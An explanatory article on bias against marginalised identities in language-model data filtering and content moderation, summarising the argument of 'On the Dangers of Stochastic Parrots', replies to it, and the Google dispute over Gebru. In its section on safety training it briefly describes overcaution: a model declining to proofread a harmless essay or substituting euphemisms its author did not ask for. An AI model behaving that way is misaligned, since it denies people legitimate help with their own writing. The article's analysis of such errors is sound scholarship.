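# Bias against marginalised identities in language-model filtering and moderation, and the critique by Bender et al.

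## Where text is filtered, and who can lose by it

Companies that build language models filter their training text, and online platforms run similar programs on what people post, to keep out spam, pornography, abuse and hate. Some filters also remove harmless text by or about people with a marginalised identity, meaning membership of a group with less social power, for example by race, sexuality, gender, disability or religion. The usual examples are African American English, discussion of LGBTQ life, and slurs reclaimed by the people they target. In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, included this problem in a wider case against ever larger language models.

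A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next. Developers train it by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. This text, most of it from the web, is called the pretraining data, and the model first learns about any group of people from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with public data and code, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

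A hypothetical web page can illustrate where text is filtered. A gay Black man publishes an essay on his own website about coming out to his family. He affectionately calls himself and his friends the f-slur, an insult for gay men, which makes it a reclaimed slur. He also quotes the boy who shouted the word at him in school. This is counter-speech, which quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it. He writes his grandmother's lines the way she speaks. The essay attacks no one, so a filter that removes it as harmful has made a mistake.

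### On the way into the training data

The first program to reach the essay is a crawler, which follows links from page to page and saves copies. Its rules concern whether another site links to the page and whether the site's owner has asked crawlers to stay away. The crawler may never find a small personal site that few others link to, and the essay will then be missing from every collection that draws on that crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes new crawls, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that a page in Common Crawl is not yet in a training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and had 38.7 billion left after a first round of rules. Rules on length, symbols and repetition, which have nothing to do with offensive content, removed about three quarters of the pool, while rules on web addresses removed less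 than 1%.

Those address rules are one form of blocklist. *FLUX* (2026) sets out a typical sequence. A program looks up the page's domain in a public catalogue of unwanted sites and rejects the page if the domain appears under any heading. If the catalogue's compilers have filed the essay's host as an adult site, every page on that host is rejected before any program reads its text. The address is then checked against three lists of bad words. A word on the first list counts only when punctuation sets it off. A word on the second counts anywhere, even inside a longer word, so a list containing "sex" would catch an address containing "Essex". The third list requires two matches.

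The other form of blocklist removes any document whose text contains a listed word, as happened in Google's C4 corpus. A single use of the f-slur would remove the whole essay, because a word list can't distinguish the author's use of the word from the schoolboy's.

Ettinger and colleagues next filtered pages by language. They used fastText, a small, fast text classifier, to score how likely each page was to be English, and set the threshold at 0.65. The grandmother's lines start to matter at this step because she speaks African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety used by many Black Americans and also called African American Language (AAL) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Its structure is "as systematic and as normal" as that of other Englishes, according to ORAAL (2018), a University of Oregon online resource on the variety. Not every Black American speaks it, and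 those who do use it to varying degrees.

Two features of AAE grammar illustrate its rules. One is habitual "be". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety explains that "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. The other is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "He nice". ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* notes that speakers keep "am", so "I coming over" breaks the rules of AAE. Both features occur in an example from APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, "She be telling people she eight", which means that she is always telling people she is eight. Correcting the "be" to "is" changes the meaning. Researchers who test filters on AAE often compare it with White-aligned English, their label for text resembling the English of mostly white areas of the United States.

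A quality filter keeps documents that resemble a chosen reference. Developers train a classifier to distinguish the kind of text they want from ordinary web pages by its words and phrases, then use it to score every new page. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) classified the filters described in 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Their example of a quality filter is the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose reference text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. For Olmo 3, the reference was a mixture of lay explanations, instructions with answers, and chatbot conversations. "Quality" therefore means similarity to the reference text the developers chose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a corpus of openly licensed text, refers to "some notion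 of quality".

A memoir with dialogue in AAE looks little like an encyclopaedia article or a chatbot's answer. A quality filter could score it badly for that reason, though whether this happens would need testing. Filtering can also reduce a text's share of the training data without removing it. Ettinger and colleagues divided the pages on each topic into twenty tiers by quality score and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In their illustrative curve, the bottom 40% of pages disappear and the top 5% appear seven times, so an essay with a middling score may appear only once.

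A toxicity classifier scores how rude, hateful or harmful a text is. It learns from comments that people have labelled, and developers choose the score above which a page is removed. Because the classifier takes in the surrounding words, it could in principle tell affectionate uses of a word from abusive ones. But "gay", for example, is an identity term, a word that names a group and is not in itself an insult. If most of the labelled comments containing "gay" are abusive, the word alone may raise a text's score.

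Filters of this kind are still in use. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier for sensitive content, followed by language models that rate each page on several scales, including safety. Developers can also flag text without deleting it. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did this with toxic text and used the information at a later step. If developers delete the essay, its author is unlikely ever to find out.

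### After pretraining

Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, partly so that it refuses dangerous or abusive requests. The essay is already either in the data or out of it by this point, but safety training determines how the model responds when someone brings it a similar text. If the examples and ratings reward caution about every slur, the model may decline to proofread the essay, or replace the author's word with a euphemism he did not ask for. With too little caution, the model may write the same slur as an insult when a user asks for one.

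The last point is moderation, which happens when the author posts the essay on a social platform. Many platforms send posts to a commercial service that scores them with a toxicity classifier. The platform then leaves the post up, hides it, removes it or passes it to a person. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI among the providers. It explains that platforms want these services because human moderation is expensive and hard to scale, and exposes outsourced, badly paid workers to distressing material. Chatbots have a similar checkpoint. A guard model, which is a language model tuned to judge whether a text or request breaks a safety policy, can check the user's prompt before the main model answers, and the answer before the user receives it.

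Moderation can make two kinds of error. Over-moderation flags or removes legitimate speech. The writer loses his readers, and after a few removals he may stop writing about the subject. He can at least notice that a post is missing, and some platforms let him appeal. Under-moderation leaves harmful speech up, such as replies to his post that call him the f-slur as an insult, and he may leave the platform because of them.

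### Counting the errors

Hartmann and colleagues tie over-moderation to a high false positive rate and under-moderation to a high false negative rate. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses.

| Post | Harmful? | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat against a gay neighbour | Yes | Flags | Correct |
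| 2. The f-slur aimed at a stranger | Yes | Flags | Correct |
| 3. Call to drive Muslims out of a town | Yes | Flags | Correct |
| 4. Politely worded claim that Black people are worth less | Yes | Passes | False negative |
| 5. Gay man calls himself the f-slur | No | Flags | False positive |
| 6. Reply quoting an insult to condemn it | No | Flags | False positive |
| 7. Bread recipe | No | Passes | Correct |
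| 8. Question about bus times | No | Passes | Correct |
| 9. Film review | No | Passes | Correct |
| 10. Birthday greeting | No | Passes | Correct |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here two out of six, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it does not flag, here one out of four, or 25%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that it classifies correctly, here seven out of ten, or 70%.

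Accuracy counts both kinds of error the same, so it can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the classifier handles 100 posts in AAE and 100 in White-aligned English, with the same proportion of harmful posts in each.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts that the classifier flags | 16 | 4 |
| Harmful posts | 20 | 20 |
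| Harmful posts that the classifier passes | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 80% |

The classifier makes twenty mistakes in each group, yet a harmless post written in AAE is four times as likely to be removed as one from the other group. Changing the threshold would not automatically close this gap. If the classifier flags posts at a lower score, it catches more harmful posts but also more harmless ones, and the error rates for the two groups may change by different amounts.

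It also matters whether "group" refers to the people who write or the people written about. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, complain that research on "racial bias" often blurs the two. False positives harm authors, while false negatives harm the targets of abuse. If the sixteen harmful posts missed in the right-hand column were attacks on Black users, both kinds of error would harm the same group.

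Harmful pages may be a small minority of pretraining data, and in that case even a low false positive rate can do a lot of damage. If 1% of a million pages are harmful, a filter with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5% removes 9,000 harmful pages and 49,500 harmless ones. About 85% of the pages it removes are therefore harmless, and whether that matters depends largely on whose pages they are.

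### Portrayal and denial

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) places allocational harm mainly in employment, finance and housing. It illustrates representational harm with an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

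A platform that takes down the essay denies its author an audience and perhaps some income, which is a harm of allocation. Filtering the essay out of pretraining data doesn't deny him anything he applied for, but if thousands of similar pages are also removed, the model learns about gay Black men from what remains, which may be mostly news reports and other people's opinions. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) divide representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Removing these pages could lead to erasure, which they consider especially hard to identify because it often consists in something missing.

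The classification is not settled. Stranisci and Hardmeier count every form of under-representation as allocative and cite Blodgett and colleagues in support, although under that paper's definition a failure to recognise a group is representational. The original definition seems more useful for training data, since leaving out a web page does not deny anyone a job or loan. A model trained on little AAE may also work less well for people who write in it, a harm that fits neither category neatly. Corvi and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) names the corresponding standard "capability fairness", meaning performance that is equal across groups or differs only with good reason.

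Researchers have often justified studying how models portray social groups by pointing to possible later effects on who gets opportunities. For instance, a stereotype in a model might distort the sorting of job applications. Blodgett and colleagues object that many papers invoke such effects without measuring them. They argue that portrayal matters in itself, because beliefs about a way of speaking tend to become beliefs about the people who speak that way.

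## The argument of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. Models were growing fast. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues argued that the harms of this growth fell mostly on people with marginalised identities, and that researchers should put more of their effort elsewhere.

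In lecture slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) calls the paper a survey and position paper without "new data analysis or experiments". Seven people pooled their knowledge of other people's research to write it, but after a dispute with Google only four signed it. Its figures therefore come almost entirely from earlier studies, and its own contribution is mostly the inferences that connect them.

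### Who ends up in the training data

Bender and colleagues argue that even a collection as large as Common Crawl mostly reflects the hegemonic viewpoint, their term for the outlook of a society's dominant groups, because those groups have an advantage at every step in turning people's writing into training data.

1. Some groups write more of the web than others. Internet data over-represents younger people and people from developed countries, and the sites that developers draw on are narrower still. For GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, the developers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. The authors cite a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.
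2. Harassment makes the large platforms less welcoming to some people. Leslie Kay Jones, whom the authors cite, documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. Jones also reported harassment of trans people, disabled people, immigrants, sex workers and victims of domestic abuse, among others. The people who stay go on adding text and shaping the platform to suit themselves, which makes it less welcoming still.
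3. Crawlers are less likely to find the places where the others talk instead. The authors' example is a community of older people in the US and UK who blog about age discrimination. Other sites link to such blogs less often.
4. Filters then remove some of what the crawlers have found.
5. Therefore, web text over-represents the hegemonic viewpoint, and collecting more of it in the same way does not correct this.

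"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives two examples of filters. GPT-3's quality filter reportedly worked well against unintelligible documents, but nobody had measured what else it removed. The blocklist for Google's C4 corpus contained about 400 words, most of them related to sex, along with a few racial slurs and terms such as "swastika". The list also includes "twink", gay slang for a slim, young-looking man. The paper, which credits this observation to William Agnew, concludes that the list must weaken the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people have built for themselves.

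Bender et al. accept that the blocklist may work against pornography and some kinds of hate speech. They worry that it also removes pages on which people reclaim slurs or describe their own group favourably, since a model has few other places to learn such uses. They had no count of the pages lost, and the number cannot be inferred from the presence of the word "twink" on the list. Other researchers later measured the blocklist's effect.

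A group's share of the data can fall sharply without a large loss at any one step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group makes up 10% of the population and its text survives each of the four steps at 80% of the rate of everyone else's. After four steps its text survives at 41% of that rate (0.8⁴), and the group's share of the data has fallen from 10% to a little over 4%. If developers collect ten times as many pages the same way, the share stays the same but the number of pages by the group grows tenfold. Bender et al. don't discuss whether a model might learn more about a group from the larger number alone.

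Bender et al. have better evidence about who takes part online than about what the training text contains. The Pew survey counted Reddit's users, whereas GPT-2's data consisted of the pages they linked to, which other people may have written. Bender et al. also state that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the US and UK populations, but they cite no count of such views in the data or the populations. It is reasonable to guess that a platform that suspends the victims of threats will keep more of the people who make them, though this is not established.

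### Value lock

The next part of the argument concerns time.

6. Social movements change the words people use about a subject, and also which events they think worth recording.
7. A trained model reflects the language of the period its text came from.
8. Training a large model costs too much for developers to repeat it as often as language changes.
9. Therefore, technology that relies on these models keeps older, less inclusive ways of speaking in use. The authors call this value lock.

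For the first of these claims, Bender and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia during the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement. Editors began to cover shootings of Black people more fully and sooner after they happened. They also wrote or updated articles about earlier deaths, connecting them into one story. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from a few years earlier would have learned from less complete coverage that mostly treated each death separately.

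Newer text would solve only part of the problem. News organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and to report violent ones critically, so a model could misrepresent a movement even if its training text were recent. Bender et al. suggest that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) might help if developers chose the examples carefully and tested the result. Bender's slides cite a 2021 study by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison as a "partial proof of concept".

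This part of the argument includes no test of a language model for value lock. The Wikipedia study supports the claim that language changes, and the claim about retraining is the authors' judgement of what companies could afford in 2021. The retraining claim applies less to a company that trains new models often. The point about news coverage would still apply to that company, and so would a related problem with blocklists. A list compiled before a group reclaimed a word will keep blocking the word as an insult until someone edits the list.

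### Why bias tests are not enough

Developers might reply that they can test a finished model and correct whatever they find. Bender and colleagues think such tests are valuable and cite many of them. In one, BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The researchers also found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in the texts they examined about mental illness. Other studies found that people marginalised in two ways, such as by race and gender, faced more bias than the two biases would predict separately. Samuel Gehman and co-authors showed that models such as GPT-3 can produce text with high toxicity scores after a harmless prompt. They also found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data.

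The authors' point is that tests like these cannot find every risk.

10. The measuring tools are themselves biased. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, gave higher scores to sentences that contained identity terms, or even particular people's names.
11. Testers find only the biases they look for. Most studies start from the categories that US law protects, such as race and gender. A team that has never heard of caste will not test for prejudice against Dalits.
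12. Someone has to define harm, and people disagree about it. Men and women, for example, differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online, and the #MeToo movement changed many people's views. Any definition that developers write into software will agree with some people and not others.
13. Therefore, a model that passes its bias tests may still be harmful, and developers should judge its output in relation to particular social settings and marginalised perspectives.

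The unreliable scores matter especially for filtering, because developers may use the same kind of classifier to clean the training data and to check the finished model. If the classifier treats "gay" as a sign of abuse, it will remove harmless pages about gay people and later score a model well for rarely mentioning them. The problem also affects some of the evidence cited in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Gehman et al. measured toxicity with these scores, so an unknown part of what they counted as toxic may have been harmless.

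This is the best-supported part of the case against relying on technical fixes. Two of its premises rest on published measurements. The claim about unexamined categories needs little evidence, because nobody can list in advance every group that a model might treat badly.

### Documentation debt

If tests of the finished model miss problems, the remaining place to look is the training data. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the data has a problem that grows with the size of the dataset.

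14. Nobody can correct a dataset's faults, or hold its makers responsible for them, without knowing what is in it and how it got there.
15. Past a certain size, a dataset becomes too large for anyone to document afterwards.
16. Therefore, developers should set aside money for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that money allows them to document.

Bender et al. use the term "documentation debt" for having data that is both undocumented and too large to document later. They adapted the idea from software, where programmers who put off documenting their code leave the work to whoever comes next. They suggest following the example of archivists, who devote substantial resources to deciding what to collect and recording where it came from.

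This is also where Bender and colleagues come closest to answering the question in their title. A dataset is too big when its makers no longer have the capacity to describe it, so a well-funded team could responsibly collect more data than a small team. They give no number of parameters or gigabytes at which a model becomes too big.

Records would not have stopped a filter from removing pages from C4, but they would have let an outsider find out which pages were removed and complain. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asserts that documentation after the fact is impossible, but does not show it. The paper leaves open the empirical question of how much of the work programs could do by sampling pages or counting words.

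### Who pays for the computing

Bender and colleagues put the environmental argument before all the others and say that at this scale it should be the first consideration.

17. Large models take a great deal of energy and money to train and run.
18. Climate change harms the world's most marginalised communities first.
19. Most language technology serves people who are already privileged.
20. Therefore, many of the people who bear the environmental cost of large models get little or nothing from them.

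The energy figures come from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and two co-authors, who estimated that developing one translation model, including an automatic search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about that much in 57 years. A single training run of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Improving an English-to-German system by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, could cost about $150,000 in extra computing. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adds that a widely used model may consume more energy answering its users than it did in training.

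Bender et al. ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, and the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan in 2020 to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. Even in rich countries, a voice assistant is most useful to someone who can afford the device and speaks a variety of the language that it handles well. Bender et al. describe a double punishment, in which marginalised communities are the least likely to benefit from large models and the most likely to suffer the environmental damage. They add that any prejudice the models reproduce will mostly harm the same people.

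The energy estimates differ enormously depending on whether they cover one training run or a whole architecture search. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not estimate language models' share of the world's emissions, so its figures cannot show how much the models contributed to floods in Sudan. The unfairness it describes would exist even if that share were small, but it would matter less.

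"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that if the best results require hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, few universities can afford to take part, and the companies that can will choose which languages to work on.

### Form without meaning

The paper's best known claim, and the source of its title, is that language models do not understand language. This claim draws on *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). They start by defining form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language.

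They write meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose for which someone can use the expression. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A shared language helps by supplying a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between each expression and its conventional meaning s, which is the same wherever the expression is used. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The conventional meaning of "Napoleon" is a person's name, and the listener has to work out from the situation that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

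Their argument then runs as follows.

21. To learn meaning, a learner needs some evidence of what lies on the other side of the relation, either intents or conventional meanings.
22. A system whose only training is to predict text sees expressions and nothing else.
23. Therefore, such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

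O can manage small talk because a reply only has to fit the messages before it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object and could not build the catapult, but B used to praise similar messages, so O sends praise. A may well be satisfied, though only because she has read a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The deception fails because O would have to know what sticks and bears are like to answer.

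Bender and Koller typed the bear message into GPT-2, which generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, and critics have cited this against the argument, but it was never mainly a prediction about one question. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but not on any program's inputs and outputs. If someone asked it to run a program, it would have had no data from which to learn what that means.

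Bender and Koller limit their 2020 claim in ways that people often overlook in later disputes. It covers only systems trained solely to predict text. If the data also contains photographs matched with words, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, a system might learn some meaning from those. The Java example has an exception too, because some code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. They also accept that a model can learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning from form alone. Modern chatbots receive further training on human ratings of their answers, so the 2020 argument does not apply to them without further argument.

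Bender and colleagues took over the conclusion and drew another from it about research.

24. Therefore, high scores on tests of understanding do not show that a model understands, and the effort that goes into raising them may be leading the field in the wrong direction.

Bender et al. also cited experimental evidence that language models do not understand language. When other researchers edited the questions in tests of language understanding to remove accidental clues, such as words that tended to occur with the right answer, BERT's performance collapsed. These experiments cover only particular tests and a model from 2019, so the general claim rests on the argument that language models are trained on the form of language without access to its meaning.

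Bender et al. call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their account, it joins pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, takes the phrase to mean a system that writes fluently with no informed intention and no accountability. This is a weaker claim because it leaves open how much the system has learned about the world.

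Salvaggio has the most trouble with the statement that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies tune their systems for an imagined reader. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also states that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. An easy objection is that the web is full of people doing exactly that, but Salvaggio answers that the data preserves the words of those exchanges and not the intent behind them. Bender gives a similar answer to the claim that humans are parrots too, saying in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* that we reuse other people's phrases because they are meaningful to us.

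### From fluent text to harm

The argument about training data and the argument about meaning come together when a model's text reaches a reader.

25. People automatically interpret fluent text in a language they know as something that somebody means.
26. A model reproduces the patterns in its training data, including prejudiced ones, and can amplify them.
27. Nobody need be accountable for what the model writes.
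28. Therefore, the spread of such text will harm people, and marginalised people most of all.

Bender and colleagues describe the prejudice in training data as a continuum. At one end are phrases such as "woman doctor", which imply that doctors are normally men. Further along are contested terms such as "illegal immigrants", and at the far end are slurs. A blocklist can catch some of the slurs, but not a writer who belittles a woman's account of sexism by calling it a "tantrum", because the word is ordinary. A word list can therefore remove harmless text by a marginalised group, as in the "twink" example, and keep text that demeans one.

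Readers who belong to a group that the model's text demeans may feel insulted. They may also experience stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a prejudice about people like oneself. Other readers may pick up a stereotype, or have one reinforced, and then discriminate. Some of the text will end up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model.

Language models can also cause harm in other ways. A company may use a biased model inside a program that sorts people or documents, and neither its staff nor the people affected will see the bias. Extremists could use a model to write posts from invented forum members, so that a recruit feels surrounded by allies. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had already shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist. Fluent machine translation can hide mistakes. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software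 translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Finally, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors got a language model to output personal information from its training data, and found that larger models output more of it.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Researchers had shown that models can write abusive text and leak data, and psychologists had studied the effects of slights and stereotypes that come from people. Bender et al. cite no study that traces an act of discrimination to someone's reading of a model's text, and they present that link as a prediction. The arrest did happen, but the error was in a short phrase, and they use it to suggest what longer and more fluent mistranslations might do.

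### What the authors recommend

Bender and colleagues want researchers to do most of this work before they collect any data, because people who have already invested in a project are less willing to change it. They recommend that developers and researchers should:

- Choose what to put into a dataset, seeking out communities that are under-represented online, instead of collecting everything and trying to remove the bad parts. They mention oral history projects as an inspiration.
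- Document the data within a planned budget, including the reasons for selecting it, the uses it suits and the people whom errors might harm.
- Report energy use and treat efficiency as part of a model's performance.
- Hold pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes.
- Practise value sensitive design, a set of methods for identifying everyone a technology affects, finding out what they value and designing for it. This includes people who never use the product, such as a blogger whose pages a filter deletes.
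- Study how models achieve their results, and look for methods that need less data, instead of building larger models to win benchmarks.

Bender et al. see filtering as something developers resort to when they have collected text without deciding what they want, and they do not propose a better blocklist or a more accurate classifier. In slides from 2022, Bender noted that documentation had become more common and that the development of large models had not slowed.

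"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also considers who would lose if researchers followed its advice. Larger language models had helped improve speech recognition, and automatic captions can give Deaf and hard of hearing people access to audio they could not otherwise follow. The paper replies that the largest models were too slow for live captions and that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition. If large models prove essential, it suggests treating them as a dual-use technology, one that can serve both good and harmful ends. Developers could invisibly mark synthetic text so that others can detect it, and governments could regulate its use. The paper is stricter about systems that imitate humans convincingly, calling such work "a bright line in ethical AI development" and saying that researchers should first understand its effects on society.

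### What depends on the claim about meaning

Many readers know the paper only for its description of language models as "stochastic parrots", but most of its other conclusions would hold even if the models understood something.

| Conclusion | Needs the claim about meaning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web text over-represents dominant groups | No | It concerns who writes and which pages survive |
| Models keep older views in use | No | It concerns the age of the data and the cost of retraining |
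| Passing bias tests does not prove safety | No | It concerns the tests |
| Developers should collect only what they can document | No | It concerns the developers' knowledge of the data |
| Environmental costs and benefits fall on different people | No | It concerns energy, climate and access |
| Prejudiced text from models harms people | Mostly not | Fluent text and a reader who takes it seriously are enough |
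| Models can leak personal data | No | It concerns memorised text |
| A reader who finds intent in a model's text is mistaken | Yes | A model that had intents could communicate them |
| Chasing test scores leads away from understanding | Yes | If prediction can teach meaning, larger models may be a way to reach it |

Bender and colleagues say that the risk of leaks does not depend on how coherent the text seems. Prejudiced text is a less clear case because they explain the harm partly by readers' mistaken belief that someone is speaking to them. But a model that understood a slur and wrote it anyway would hurt the reader at least as much. Their argument here needs the premise that nobody is accountable for the text. Whether that is true depends on companies and laws as well as on what goes on inside a model. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay critical of the slogan, calls many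 of the paper's points "important and defensible".

The advice to move away from ever larger models is supported both by their drawbacks and by the claim that they cannot learn meaning from text. If that claim is right, the field gains little understanding in return for the energy, money and undocumented data that go into them. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh these drawbacks against much larger benefits.

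## The case for filtering and for large models

Many researchers who accept that language models can harm marginalised people still think filters are worth having and larger models are worth building. They have answers to much of Bender and colleagues' argument, and some have found faults in the paper itself.

### Why developers filter

The main argument for filtering is that unfiltered web text would be worse for the marginalised people whom filtering can harm. A model that learns the word "gay" largely from insults and pornography is likely to write about gay people in the same way. Bender and colleagues accept part of this argument, acknowledging that C4's blocklist may keep out pornography and the many stereotypes in it.

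An unfiltered dataset would not be neutral either. It would over-represent the people who write most on the web and whatever the crawler happens to find, so a developer who declines to filter has still made a selection. On this view, a filter that removes harmless pages by gay writers has a defect, which developers should measure and reduce while continuing to filter.

This defence requires filtering to do more good than harm. Suppose a filter removes R harmful pages and L harmless ones. Keeping a harmful page would do damage d, and losing a harmless page does damage c. The condition is then R × d > L × c, or d/c > L/R. In the earlier example of a million pages, the filter removed 9,000 harmful pages and 49,500 harmless ones, so L/R is 5.5. Filtering is therefore worthwhile if keeping a harmful page does more than 5.5 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. That seems plausible for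 a page that calls for the murder of gay people, and less so for a page with one crude joke.

Dataset builders often give more practical reasons for filtering. Colin Raffel and co-authors, who built C4 at Google, explained in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* (2020) that much scraped text, including offensive language, placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying, such as summarising articles and answering questions. OpenAI's developers presented GPT-3's filter as a way to raise the average quality of the data. These are sensible engineering reasons, but someone who removes slurs because they are unhelpful has little cause to check whose pages are removed along with them.

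Critics reply that averages don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose that 5,000 of the 49,500 harmless pages were by gay writers, while only 500 of the 9,000 harmful pages attacked gay people. That is 10 harmless pages for every harmful one, compared with 5.5 across all pages, so a filter that is worthwhile overall could still leave gay people worse off. Developers also can't reduce a defect they haven't measured, and GPT-3's developers hadn't measured the one in their filter. Bender and colleagues would rather have developers choose what goes into the training data than try "haphazardly to weed out" the bad parts later.

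Choosing what goes into the training data would reduce the need for filters, but a team that wants trillions of words cannot choose pages by hand, so a program has to do most of the selection. The defence therefore holds for filtering in general. Whether it holds for a particular filter depends on how much abuse the filter keeps out of the model's output and whose pages it discards. Researchers have since measured both.

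### The dispute at Google

The first objections to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came from inside Google, before the paper was public. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, mentioned the draft to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020, and Google approved it a day later.

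In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. By Gebru's account, the objections were that the paper was too bleak, that it treated some topics "casually", and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper.

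According to Simonite, Gebru then offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they achieved nothing. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and, citing the message to the list, told Gebru that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed.

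Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the email and Dean's explanation to staff. Dean wrote that Gebru's team had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He thought the paper ignored research showing that large models had become much more efficient, as well as recent work on reducing bias. He added that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company accepted her resignation.

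Gebru said that Google had fired her. She wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, she wrote, the public relations and policy staff had only asked her for updates. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" when she returned from holiday, and that Google cut off her work email before she returned.

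Both accounts agree that Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and that Google chose an earlier date than she had offered. "Fired" seems closer to what happened than "resigned", because she had offered to negotiate a departure, not resigned immediately. Dean's point about notice is also weaker than it sounds. According to a letter from a group of Google employees, cited by Vice, 41% of internal reviews took place after the deadline.

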